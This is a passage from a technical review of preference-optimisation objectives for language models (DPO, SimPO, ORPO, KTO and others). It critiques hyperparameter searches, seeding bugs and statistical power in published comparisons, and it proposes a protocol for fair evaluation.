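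All eight best betas were inside the ranges tested, but five of the best learning rates were at the edge of theirs. Three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest rate, and an even lower one might have narrowed their 5-point deficit. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might have improved with a higher one.

On Mistral, all four pairwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, but only two of the pointwise methods did, so badly placed learning rates are unlikely to explain the pairwise lead on that model. The Mistral search covered more settings for some pairwise methods, with 11 betas for ORPO, and 8 betas and 7 gammas for SimPO. But DPO and IPO had only 6 betas each and still beat every pointwise method.

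The result for 14B mathematics is less certain. NCA and Cal-DPO did best with the lowest beta and learning rate listed for them, and SimPO did best with the highest beta listed for it. SimPO led Cal-DPO by only half a point, so a wider search could easily eliminate the complete separation.

### Prompt-specific bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on removing what they call a prompt's bias, the shared level of its responses' scores, which may all be high or all be low. This bias is irrelevant to which response is better, and it doesn't affect a pairwise loss.

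Suppose the scaled scores are 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one. A pairwise, DPO-style loss is $-\log\sigma(3-1) = 0.13$, and a pointwise, ASFT-style loss is $-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1) = 1.36$. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss is still 0.13 but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63, although the ranking and the gap do not change.

The gradients show the same thing. In a pairwise loss, the derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero and nothing pushes the shared level up or down. In the ASFT-style loss they add up to

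$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scaled scores. This is 0.68 at scores of 3 and 1. The loss still pushes the chosen score up slightly, with a derivative of −0.05, but it pushes the rejected score down much harder, with a derivative of 0.73, so the shared level falls.

If this explanation is right, a pointwise loss should do the most harm on tasks of medium difficulty for the model. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity both to remove the bias and to rank the responses. On a very hard task, it can't remove much of the bias with either kind of loss. On tasks in between, a pointwise loss uses capacity that the model needs for the harder pairs.

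A toy experiment supports the mechanism. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained neural networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers. In one version, they added 0.9 to both numbers for half the prompts. They repeated each configuration with 1,000 random seeds. Without the added bias, all losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with about three hidden units, but the difference disappeared in networks with more than four.

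They also measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts. In the toy networks, this share was lower after pointwise training, as predicted. It was also lower in the Llama 8B chat models, but the 3B results were mixed.

That supports the claim that pointwise losses remove bias, but not the claim that removing it lowers quality. The first claim would be expected from the form of the losses even if the second were false. The toy experiment does test the second claim, but with beta fixed at 1 for every loss, and tuning beta made a large difference to ASFT on real tasks. The difficulty of the real tasks was also judged after the results were known. The 3B results did not separate the methods on either task, and this is explained by summarisation being "too easy" and chat "too hard". A stronger test would be to measure difficulty beforehand and predict where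 the gap should appear.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' theory covers only training on a fixed set of pairs, not online training. They also leave open whether removing the bias might be useful for some purposes.

### A wider survey with a fixed budget

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered more methods with a coarser search. They report more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. Besides preference objectives such as DPO, IPO and KTO, they included classic reinforcement learning methods and methods that generate several responses and learn from the best. The number of algorithms varies within the paper, from 16 in the introduction to 17 in the abstract and 18 in the table of win rates.

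All runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters that had already learned the task. There were three setups: Reddit summaries with a learned reward model, the same summaries with a rule-based reward, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a learned reward model. For each algorithm, Spangher and colleagues tried three learning rates, three weights on the KL term and three values of a parameter specific to the method, chosen after talking to its inventors. A selection of the win rates against the SFT model, in per cent, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge:

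| Method | How it learns | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | compares each response's reward with its group's average | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | classic reinforcement learning | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | preference pairs | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | preference pairs | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N | imitates the best of several responses | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | classic reinforcement learning | 58 | 59 |
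| KTO | labels on single responses | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | preference pairs | 48 | 52 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N as consistent top performers. This is generous to IPO, whose 51% win rate on the second task is barely better than no preference training. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.3 points, and two methods must differ by about 9 points before the gap is clear. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is therefore uncertain, while KTO's 12-point deficit to DPO is probably real for these settings. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%, which adds uncertainty.

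The equal budget removes one source of unfairness, but the range each grid covers can still favour some methods. Neighbouring learning rates are ten times apart, whereas the rates in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues differ by less than a factor of two. DPO did best at $10^{-7}$, the lowest rate listed, in all three setups. Some of the best runs for other methods used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is not in the described grid. The grid also does not account for all the runs, since 27 configurations for each of 18 algorithms in three setups come to 1,458.

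Beta is also hard to interpret. Spangher and colleagues list values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO, and 0 was best in two setups. In the ordinary DPO loss, a beta of 0 makes the loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. The parameter must have a different role here, perhaps as the weight of an extra penalty. This study's version of DPO also collects new preferences during training, so its good result is weak evidence about the offline objective.

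Spangher and colleagues found that the best runs tended to have low learning rates and low sampling temperatures. They also report that weaker KL penalties did better, and suggest that small updates and a strong penalty together restrain the model too much. Their table of best settings supports the finding about learning rates better than the one about KL penalties. Across 16 algorithms and three setups, the weakest KL penalty was best 17 times, the middle one 16 times and the strongest 15 times. For DPO, the strongest penalty was best in two of the three setups. They warn that some runs earned high rewards after collapsing into repetitive output, so they also looked at win rates and text overlap with human summaries.

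### The objective compared with the data

Even a well-supported difference between objectives may be small compared with the effect of other choices. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both the algorithm and the data. They started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and scored every resulting model on 11 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions.

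DPO training on each of 14 preference datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model, so some datasets made the model worse. Chatbot Arena votes gave the lowest average and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. UltraFeedback gave the highest average.

They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, with equal amounts of labelled data for the two methods:

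| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO won every time, by 0.7 points on average. DPO's scores on any two of the five datasets in the table differ by 2.9 points on average, about four times the gain from PPO. This is a fairer comparison than the 9.5-point range across all 14 datasets, because the best and worst of 14 will differ by more than two typical ones do. Changing only the labels can also matter as much as changing the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback's responses by the average of several ratings, such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of one overall rating, DPO's score rose from 60.3 to 61.0.

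PPO differs from DPO far more than IPO or SimPO does, because it trains a reward model and generates new responses as it learns. Yet it gained an average of only 0.7 points over DPO, which suggests that changing the loss alone will often gain little on a broad set of tests. Differences on a single benchmark can be larger. PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.9 on coding, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The 5-point pairwise advantage on Llama 8B is also an AlpacaEval 2 result, so it might shrink in a broader average.

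Developers of open models have begun to compare tuned methods on their own training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes sweeps over learning rate, beta and batch size for DPO, length-normalised DPO and online DPO. It warns readers to compare scores only within the same table, because the judges and model checkpoints changed during development.

Tuning can have a larger effect than preference training itself. In their dense search over DPO's learning rate and beta, Mahadik and Golebiowski estimate that the best configuration would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst, and that DPO would win 73.3% against the SFT model it started from, which had no preference training. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 295 and 176 Elo points. If the second figure refers to the best configuration, the worst one is about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it in two comparisons out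 of three. Good settings do not always transfer, so a DPO baseline with borrowed settings could perform anywhere between the worst and best configurations.

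## Comparisons at fixed settings

Few researchers have access to the 651 GPU-days of compute that Gorbatovski and colleagues used. Those with less can instead run each method with one configuration, chosen in advance, and use any spare compute to repeat the runs with different seeds.

Besides requiring little compute, comparing methods at fixed settings gives no method extra trials. If every run shares the same data, optimiser and surrounding code, a difference in scores must come from the loss or from how well the loss suits the chosen settings. The design also matches how many users work, which is to train once with their software's default values. However, the chosen settings may suit one loss and make another perform badly.

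In a March 2026 study, Xiaoyi Li did about 240 training runs with OXRL, an open-source framework that implements 51 post-training algorithms. Training and evaluation took about 235 GPU-hours, which Li prices at roughly $705. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 66 times as many GPU-hours.

The main test of objectives used a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, already tuned to follow instructions. Li trained it on synthetic preference pairs for GSM8K with 20 objectives and five seeds each, then measured its accuracy on GSM8K problems. DPO is one of the 20, which leaves 19 comparisons with it. A selection of the results, in per cent:

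| Objective | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.27 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.31 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

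DPOP adds a penalty to DPO to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, and AlphaPO generalises SimPO. With 19 comparisons, one will often have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Only SimPO has a p-value below this threshold, and it is worse than DPO.

Li concludes that changing the loss gains about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO, which is similar to the earlier finding on image-generating networks. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO scored highest of the five methods tested.

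### A target of 5 per token

Li states that each variant ran with its published default hyperparameters, but the paper's table of settings lists a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues originally used betas of 2.0 and 2.5. The table covers the study's main runs and has no separate entry for the 20-variant comparison. SimPO scored nearly the same in both sets of runs, so the settings were probably the same too.

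These values set a target gap of 0.5/0.1 = 5 in log-probability per token, a probability ratio of $e^5 \approx 148$. Even if the model were certain of every chosen token, the average probability of the rejected tokens would have to fall below 0.7%. In their advice to users, Meng and colleagues call tuning "crucial" for SimPO and suggest a target gap of 0.25 to 0.4.

With these values the loss hardly saturates, meaning that it pushes almost as hard on pairs that the model already separates well as on the rest. The strength of the push on a pair with per-token gap $d$ is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$:

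| Per-token gap | Beta 0.1, gamma 0.5 | Beta 2.0, gamma 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

At the settings used here, a pair with a gap of 1 still gets 96% of the gradient weight it had at a gap of 0, compared with 37% at the more usual values in the last column. AdamW makes up for the small overall gradient, so training continues at a normal pace, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the trained model moves. The loss falls only from 0.97 to 0.91 as the gap grows from 0 to 1. Li found that SimPO's validation loss stayed flat in the smallest model, but at these settings it would look nearly flat even if the model were learning well.

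This makes a poor choice of beta a plausible reason for SimPO's last place, though not the only one. Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, three epochs and a batch size of 8. For the same number of pairs, these settings give 48 times as many updates as Meng and colleagues' setup. Their Llama 3 Instruct model lost 21 points in mathematics when they trained it with SimPO at this same learning rate. Running SimPO again at a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1 would show how much beta contributed. Five such runs would take about 70 minutes on one GPU, going by Li's timings.

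AlphaPO, the second-worst variant, may have had the same problem. Hugging Face gives a beta of 2.5 and a gamma of 0.1 for reproducing one of the AlphaPO paper's experiments. Li does not list the values used for AlphaPO.

### Where the values may have come from

The SimPO settings match a set of library defaults. One version of the *CPO Trainer* page in Hugging Face's TRL documentation lists a default beta of 0.1, a gamma of 0.5, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and three epochs. TRL has no separate trainer for SimPO, so users run the CPO trainer with the loss type set to "simpo" and the weight of CPO's SFT term set to zero. If they leave beta unchanged, SimPO runs with a value meant for CPO's summed log-probabilities.

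The match doesn't prove that Li took the values from TRL. The study also used a beta of 0.1 for DPO, IPO and KTO, so Li may have given every method the same value. The printed table could also be wrong. The OXRL project page directs users to example configuration files but does not list SimPO's values, so it can't be used to check the table.

Other libraries have quite different defaults for SimPO:

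| Library | Beta | Gamma | Target gap per token | Equivalent ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |
| Swift | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| torchtune | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.28 |

Swift, a training library from ModelScope, sets beta to 0.1 for CPO and 2.0 for SimPO by default. It also adds CPO's SFT term to SimPO unless the user turns that off, so its default SimPO is a hybrid of the two methods. PyTorch describes the beta in its torchtune library as typically between 2.0 and 2.5.

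"SimPO at default settings" is therefore a different method in each library. Li's result is useful to someone who would have trained SimPO with TRL's defaults, because it shows that their model may do much worse than one trained with DPO, but it is poor evidence about SimPO with the values its inventors recommend.

### SimPO's win at 7 billion parameters

The 7B runs used the same settings, and in them SimPO improved GSM8K accuracy by 10 points and DPO by 8. A beta of 0.1 therefore does not always ruin SimPO. Even at 1.5B, SimPO finished about 7 points above its starting model.

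The 7B ranking depends on how the answers are scored, though. Li's headline figures use strict matching, which requires the answer in a set format. Flexible matching accepts a number found elsewhere in the text. The 7B scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | **85.8** | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | **85.0** |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

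SimPO scores 2 points higher than DPO on the strict score and 4 points lower on the flexible one. Li attributes the strict result to better formatting. It is odd for a strict score to be higher than a flexible one. This probably happens because some responses continue after the marked answer and the flexible rule picks up a later number. At 1.5B, the two scores agreed to within 1.5 points for every method, so formatting does not explain SimPO's deficit there.

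Format also dominates the results at 3 billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 62.9% on flexible matching but only 10.7% on strict matching. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further. The training setup therefore seems to have made the model worse at mathematics whichever loss was used, and a ranking by strict score at this size mostly reflects how well the model learned the format under each method.

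The training procedure also changed with model size. The main runs up to 3B updated all the weights, while the 7B runs used LoRA. Li tested both procedures at 3B and attributes SimPO's rise to model size rather than to LoRA. However, ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* warns that SimPO with LoRA performed poorly and recommends updating all the weights, although it gives no figures.

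### What five seeds can detect

ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, yet Li counts the comparison as a null result. The test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{4.12}{\sqrt{(0.60^2 + 2.27^2)/5}} = 3.9$$

With so few seeds and such unequal spreads, that gives a p-value of 0.013. ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.2 points to pass the corrected threshold.

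The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. The approximate values below assume that scores are normally distributed and that both methods' scores vary between seeds as much as DPO's did, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points.

| True difference from DPO | Power at a threshold of 0.05 | Power at the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | under 1% |
| 2 points | 23% | 3% |
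| 4 points | 68% | 17% |
| 6 points | 95% | 50% |
| 8 points | over 99% | 83% |

An objective that was truly 4 points better than DPO would therefore miss the corrected threshold five times out of six. The true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for the comparison to have 80% power. Reaching that power would take about 12 seeds per method for a 4-point difference, and more than 150 for a 1-point difference.

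Li claims 80% power to detect differences of 1 point or more, and equates a 1-point difference with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. With DPO's spread, 0.8 standard deviations is 1.8 points. With five seeds per method, the test detects an effect of that size about 20% of the time without the correction and about 2% of the time with it.

Li also argues that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the conclusion, partly because the top-ranked variant had an effect size above 2. But an effect of more than two standard deviations is very large, and it failed the test because five seeds were too few to establish it firmly, so it is a reason to doubt the null result.

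Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest scorers, the averages of the other 18 objectives have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, whereas variation between seeds alone would produce about 1.1. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups share one average, gives $F = 5.1$. A value at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if the 18 were equally good. On these figures, the objectives do differ at the chosen settings, typically by more than the one point Li suggests, even though the data cannot establish which ones beat DPO.

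### Five seeds, one training run

These calculations assume that the five seeds produced independent runs, but a bug may have made many of the seeds meaningless. In these runs, the seed's main effect should have been to shuffle the data, but OXRL left shuffling to DistributedSampler, a PyTorch component with its own seed, which is 0 by default. OXRL never passed the run's seed to it, so every run used the data in the same order and made byte-identical updates. DPO scored exactly 51.18% at 1.5B with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

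Li discovered the bug, disclosed it, fixed it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each:

| Method | Score before the fix | Average after the fix | The three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 |

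The order of the methods stayed the same. SimPO's best seed was 7 points below DPO's worst, so its deficit at these settings is real. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, which supports the view that some of the losses differ. The old scores for DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their new ones, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, so the one data order Li had been using happened to suit both.

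Li reran four methods at 3B, but only DPO has scores from two seeds, 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not rerun the 7B models. The two seeds for each method at 7B had also given identical scores, so SimPO's win over DPO is based on one training run per method. SimPO's 2-point lead is about as large as the change in DPO's 1.5B score after the fix.

The 100-run table is harder to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with byte-identical losses across all five seeds, as the bug would cause. Yet the accuracy of every variant in the table varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li generated answers by always taking the most probable token, so identical models should have scored almost exactly the same. Perhaps the losses and accuracies come from different sets of runs, or the evaluation added randomness.

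If the 12 variants trained identically, the table contains 52 distinct training runs instead of 100. For those variants, the standard deviation would measure variation in the evaluation rather than in training. Neither the p-values nor the analysis of variance would show whether a win would hold under a different data order.

ORPO's null result depends on DPO's standard deviation, which is uncertain. It is 2.27 points in the 100-run table but only about 0.75 across the three repaired seeds. (Li reports 0.61, after dividing by the number of seeds, n, instead of n − 1.) If the true value is near 0.75, ORPO's 4.1-point lead would easily pass the corrected threshold. Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so this does not establish that ORPO is better, but the 2.27 figure could be three times too large.

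Li also describes some training runs as pathological because their losses are high, including Cal-DPO's, which ended between 10 and 45. Li may be misreading these values, because Cal-DPO's loss starts high. With a beta of 0.1, the targets in the loss are 5 and −5, so it equals $0.69 + 25 + 25 = 50.7$ before any training. If Li used that formula and that beta, the loss fell during training, and it is not surprising that Cal-DPO's accuracy, 52.2%, was higher than DPO's.

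Li's broader conclusion, that the choice of algorithm matters only on the trained task, has weak support too. The methods differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by about half a point on harder mathematics problems and on general reasoning tests. All the models had trained on GSM8K alone. Their scores on the general tests stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's, so there was hardly any training effect to compare.

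### ORPO and KTO in other studies

ORPO came first among Li's variants, but it badly degraded a model in another comparison. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small chat models on UltraFeedback with TRL and LoRA. Four of the six methods they tested are preference objectives covered in this report. GPT-5.4-mini scored the models out of 10 on MT-Bench.

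| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 6.31 | **2.12** |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 7.28 | **5.41** |

The study used one configuration per method, but learning rates and length limits differed between methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. ORPO's collapse looks more like a failed training run than a property of the objective, since tuned ORPO was among the best methods on a larger Llama model. Apart from ORPO's two collapses, the scores moved by at most 0.3 points, too little to rank the methods with only 80 answers per model.

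The failed runs matter because the study is mainly about what each method does inside the model. Sinha and colleagues looked for directions in the models' internal activations that separate preferred from rejected responses. They report that ORPO weakens these signals in Llama and Qwen, the two models it damaged. But the signals might weaken in any model that has lost most of its ability to answer questions, whatever objective caused the damage. Repeating the analysis on a successful ORPO run would show whether ORPO itself weakens them.

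*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO by training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with each method and testing the models on 13 benchmarks. When training started from an SFT model, KTO scored highest on nearly every benchmark, with a particularly clear lead on GSM8K. The exception was MMLU, where all four methods scored between 59.1% and 59.9%, below the SFT model's 60.9%.

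When Saeidi and colleagues skipped SFT and trained the base model directly, DPO and IPO did badly on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO did about as well as they had with SFT. CPO's result is unsurprising because its loss already contains an SFT term. The finding is useful to anyone who wants to omit SFT, but the experiment compares whole training recipes as well as preference losses.

Saeidi and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. All four methods had their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, out of about 63,000 available. They infer that these methods do not need much data once a model has had SFT. The settings may instead have trained the models for too long on the full dataset. If so, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have made the extra pairs useful, and KTO's lead could partly reflect a greater tolerance for overtraining. That tolerance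 would be useful to someone with fixed settings, but KTO's lead might disappear once every method had suitable settings.

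## A protocol for claiming that one objective is better

Many errors in these comparisons come from decisions that researchers make late or never write down. Working in a fixed order prevents most of these errors, if researchers settle the early steps before seeing any results.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the sense of "better", the main measure and the smallest difference that matters | Choosing whichever sense favours the new method |
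| 2. Fix the data, starting model and code | Crediting the loss with an effect of the setup |
| 3. Convert beta ranges to comparable units | Searching a sensible range for one method and a hopeless one for the other |
| 4. Give every method an equal budget over beta, learning rate and its own parameters | Rewarding the method that had more attempts |
| 5. Widen any range whose best value lies at its edge | Stopping before a baseline has reached its best |
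| 6. Select configurations on validation data | Reporting lucky benchmark scores |
| 7. Retrain the selected configurations with new seeds | Mistaking a lucky training run for a better objective |
| 8. Test on untouched benchmarks | Fitting the settings to the test |
| 9. Plot quality against KL divergence | Mistaking a different distance from the reference model for a better objective |

### Before training

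The wording of the claim determines the experiment needed to support it. "SimPO beats DPO when each gets 24 configurations" needs a hyperparameter search for each method, while "SimPO beats DPO at TRL's defaults" needs one configuration per method. Without a named main measure, a paper with four benchmarks and two models has eight chances to report a win.

The baselines must also fit the claim. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a new safety method that beats an algorithm with no safety constraint, which is to be expected. Similarly, a paper claiming that adapting beta during training helps should compare its method with DPO at a well-chosen fixed beta.

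Keeping the setup constant is easiest when all methods share one codebase. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) describes the OXRL framework, in which a researcher adds a method by writing only its loss function. That design did not prevent the seeding bug, but two quick checks would have caught it: runs with the same seed should match, and runs with different seeds should not.

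Some methods cannot share the whole setup. Pre-DPO, which Pan and colleagues propose, first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses it as the reference for a new DPO run that starts again from the SFT model. Because Pre-DPO trains twice, they also trained ordinary DPO for two epochs. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the extra epoch lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate from 36.3% to 35.2%, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3%, so extra compute is unlikely to explain the gain. Extra tuning might explain some of it, because Pre-DPO had its own hyperparameter search on top of the one that produced its reference model.

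### The search

For responses of about 300 tokens, suitable ranges for DPO and SimPO might be:

| Parameter | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 30 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Target gap per token, $\gamma/\beta$ | none | 0 to 1 |
| Configurations | 24 | 24 |

Drawing the configurations at random is better than using a grid. A grid of 24 configurations with four learning rates can test six betas for DPO, but only three for SimPO if it also covers two target gaps. Random draws test 24 different betas for each method. The calculation of expected best score at each budget also assumes random trials. Beta and the learning rate should be drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets about as many trials as the range from 0.01 to 0.1.

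Every method needs its own search over learning rates. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten versions of LoRA and found that their best learning rates were in different ranges. After tuning, ordinary LoRA often matched or beat the newer variants, so much of their reported advantage came from poorly chosen learning rates.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, show that thorough tuning can change which algorithm ranks higher. They studied ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from fixed datasets, and trained about 200 models for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ did better than IQL at published settings but worse after tuning. Most researchers can't run 200 trials per method, but they can check whether fewer were enough by seeing whether the expected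 best score is still rising steeply at the last trial.

The experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues show why widening the range of betas can be worthwhile. For ASFT on the summarisation task, they first listed betas from 0.05 to 2.0, then added five values between 0.0003 and 0.005. The best value was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the lowest beta in the original range. They also added lower betas for NCA, but its best value remained 0.0001, which was no longer at the bottom of the range.

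A best value at the edge does not always mean the range is too narrow, since two of the values on a three-value grid are edges. Omi and colleagues used a more reliable check. They compared the share of trials with at least one parameter within 5% of a range limit among the top 10% of trials and among all trials. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so their ranges were probably wide enough. If the check fails for one method, the researcher should widen that method's range and give every method the same number of extra trials.

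### Selection and final runs

A search usually trains each configuration once, so the configuration that scores best on validation data may just have had a lucky seed. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, lists selection on one seed among its limitations. One remedy that takes little extra compute is to retrain the three best configurations of each method with another seed and select on the average validation score across both seeds.

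The final runs should all use new seeds, because the selected configuration scored well in the search partly by chance. The same study recommends pairing runs so that both methods start from the same weights. This is already normal in preference training, but the researcher can also use the same data order for both runs in a pair, so that variation the order causes in both methods largely cancels out.

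The researcher should fix the judge, its version and the decoding settings before looking at any test score. The tests should cover abilities that preference training might damage, such as mathematics.

The KL curve needs no extra training because the search has already trained models at many betas. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the best learning rate at each beta and measured KL on validation prompts. Methods based on log-odds did not start near zero KL even at a high beta, because their loss has no term that ties them to the reference model. A paper can therefore compare their curves with DPO's only where the KL ranges overlap.

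### What to publish

A paper that claims a better objective should publish:

- every configuration tried, with its validation score and KL, including failed and exploratory runs
- the search ranges, how the researcher drew configurations from them, and any later extensions
- the number of runs and the total compute
- the seeds, with the final score for each one
- confidence intervals, and the sources of variation that they cover
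- the versions of the training library, inference library and judge
- the exact loss formula, with the value of every parameter, including those left at a default
- the score of each final model on each prompt, so that others can run paired tests.

Releasing this much is feasible even for a very large study. Omi and colleagues published all 162,864 trained models with their scores and hyperparameters.

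Conference rules cover only part of the list. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that omit its checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language-processing conferences, applies its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* to submissions. The AI conference IJCAI gives reviewers criteria for judging reproducibility on its *Reproducibility* page, but authors do not have to submit the checklist.

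| Information | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | IJCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hyperparameters and how they were chosen | yes | yes | yes |
| Range and number of values tried | no | not explicitly | yes |
| Results of unsuccessful configurations | no | yes | no |
| Error bars or similar statistics | yes | yes | no |
| Compute used for unreported runs | partly | yes | no |
| Library versions | only with submitted code | yes | no |

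NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) encourages but does not require authors to submit code, and says that submitted code should specify its dependencies. ACL Rolling Review comes closest to the full list. It asks authors to report hyperparameter search results even for runs they stopped early, name the dataset on which they chose hyperparameters, and make clear whether a score is a maximum, an average or the result of a single run.

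Some older checklists were stricter about hyperparameter searches than the current NeurIPS one. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* and ACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* both listed the range of each hyperparameter and the exact number of training and evaluation runs as items to report. AAAI's 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist* listed the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, and a suitable statistical test for any claimed improvement.

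These rules also have limited force. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both accept a justified "no" as an answer, and NeurIPS gives the example that error bars would take too much compute. More importantly, the rules concern disclosure rather than fairness, so a paper could satisfy all three current standards after trying 48 configurations of its own method and 12 of DPO.

### Claiming that two objectives perform equally well

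A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of no difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which requires a margin, $\delta$, for the smallest difference that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, stresses that researchers should choose and justify the margin before seeing the data.

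The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a difference of $-\delta$ or lower, and the other whether they rule out $+\delta$ or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. With $n$ seeds per method, average scores $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$, and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across seeds, the interval is

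$$(\bar{A} - \bar{B}) \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}}$$

where $t$ is about 1.86 for five seeds per method with similar spreads. These invented results have a margin of 2 points and five seeds per method:

| Observed lead | Standard deviation across seeds | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.8 to 2.6 | −1.4 to 2.2 | undecided |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 1.9 | −0.8 to 1.6 | equivalent |
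| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.3 to 1.7 | different, but by too little to matter |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 2.8 to 5.2 | better by more than the margin |

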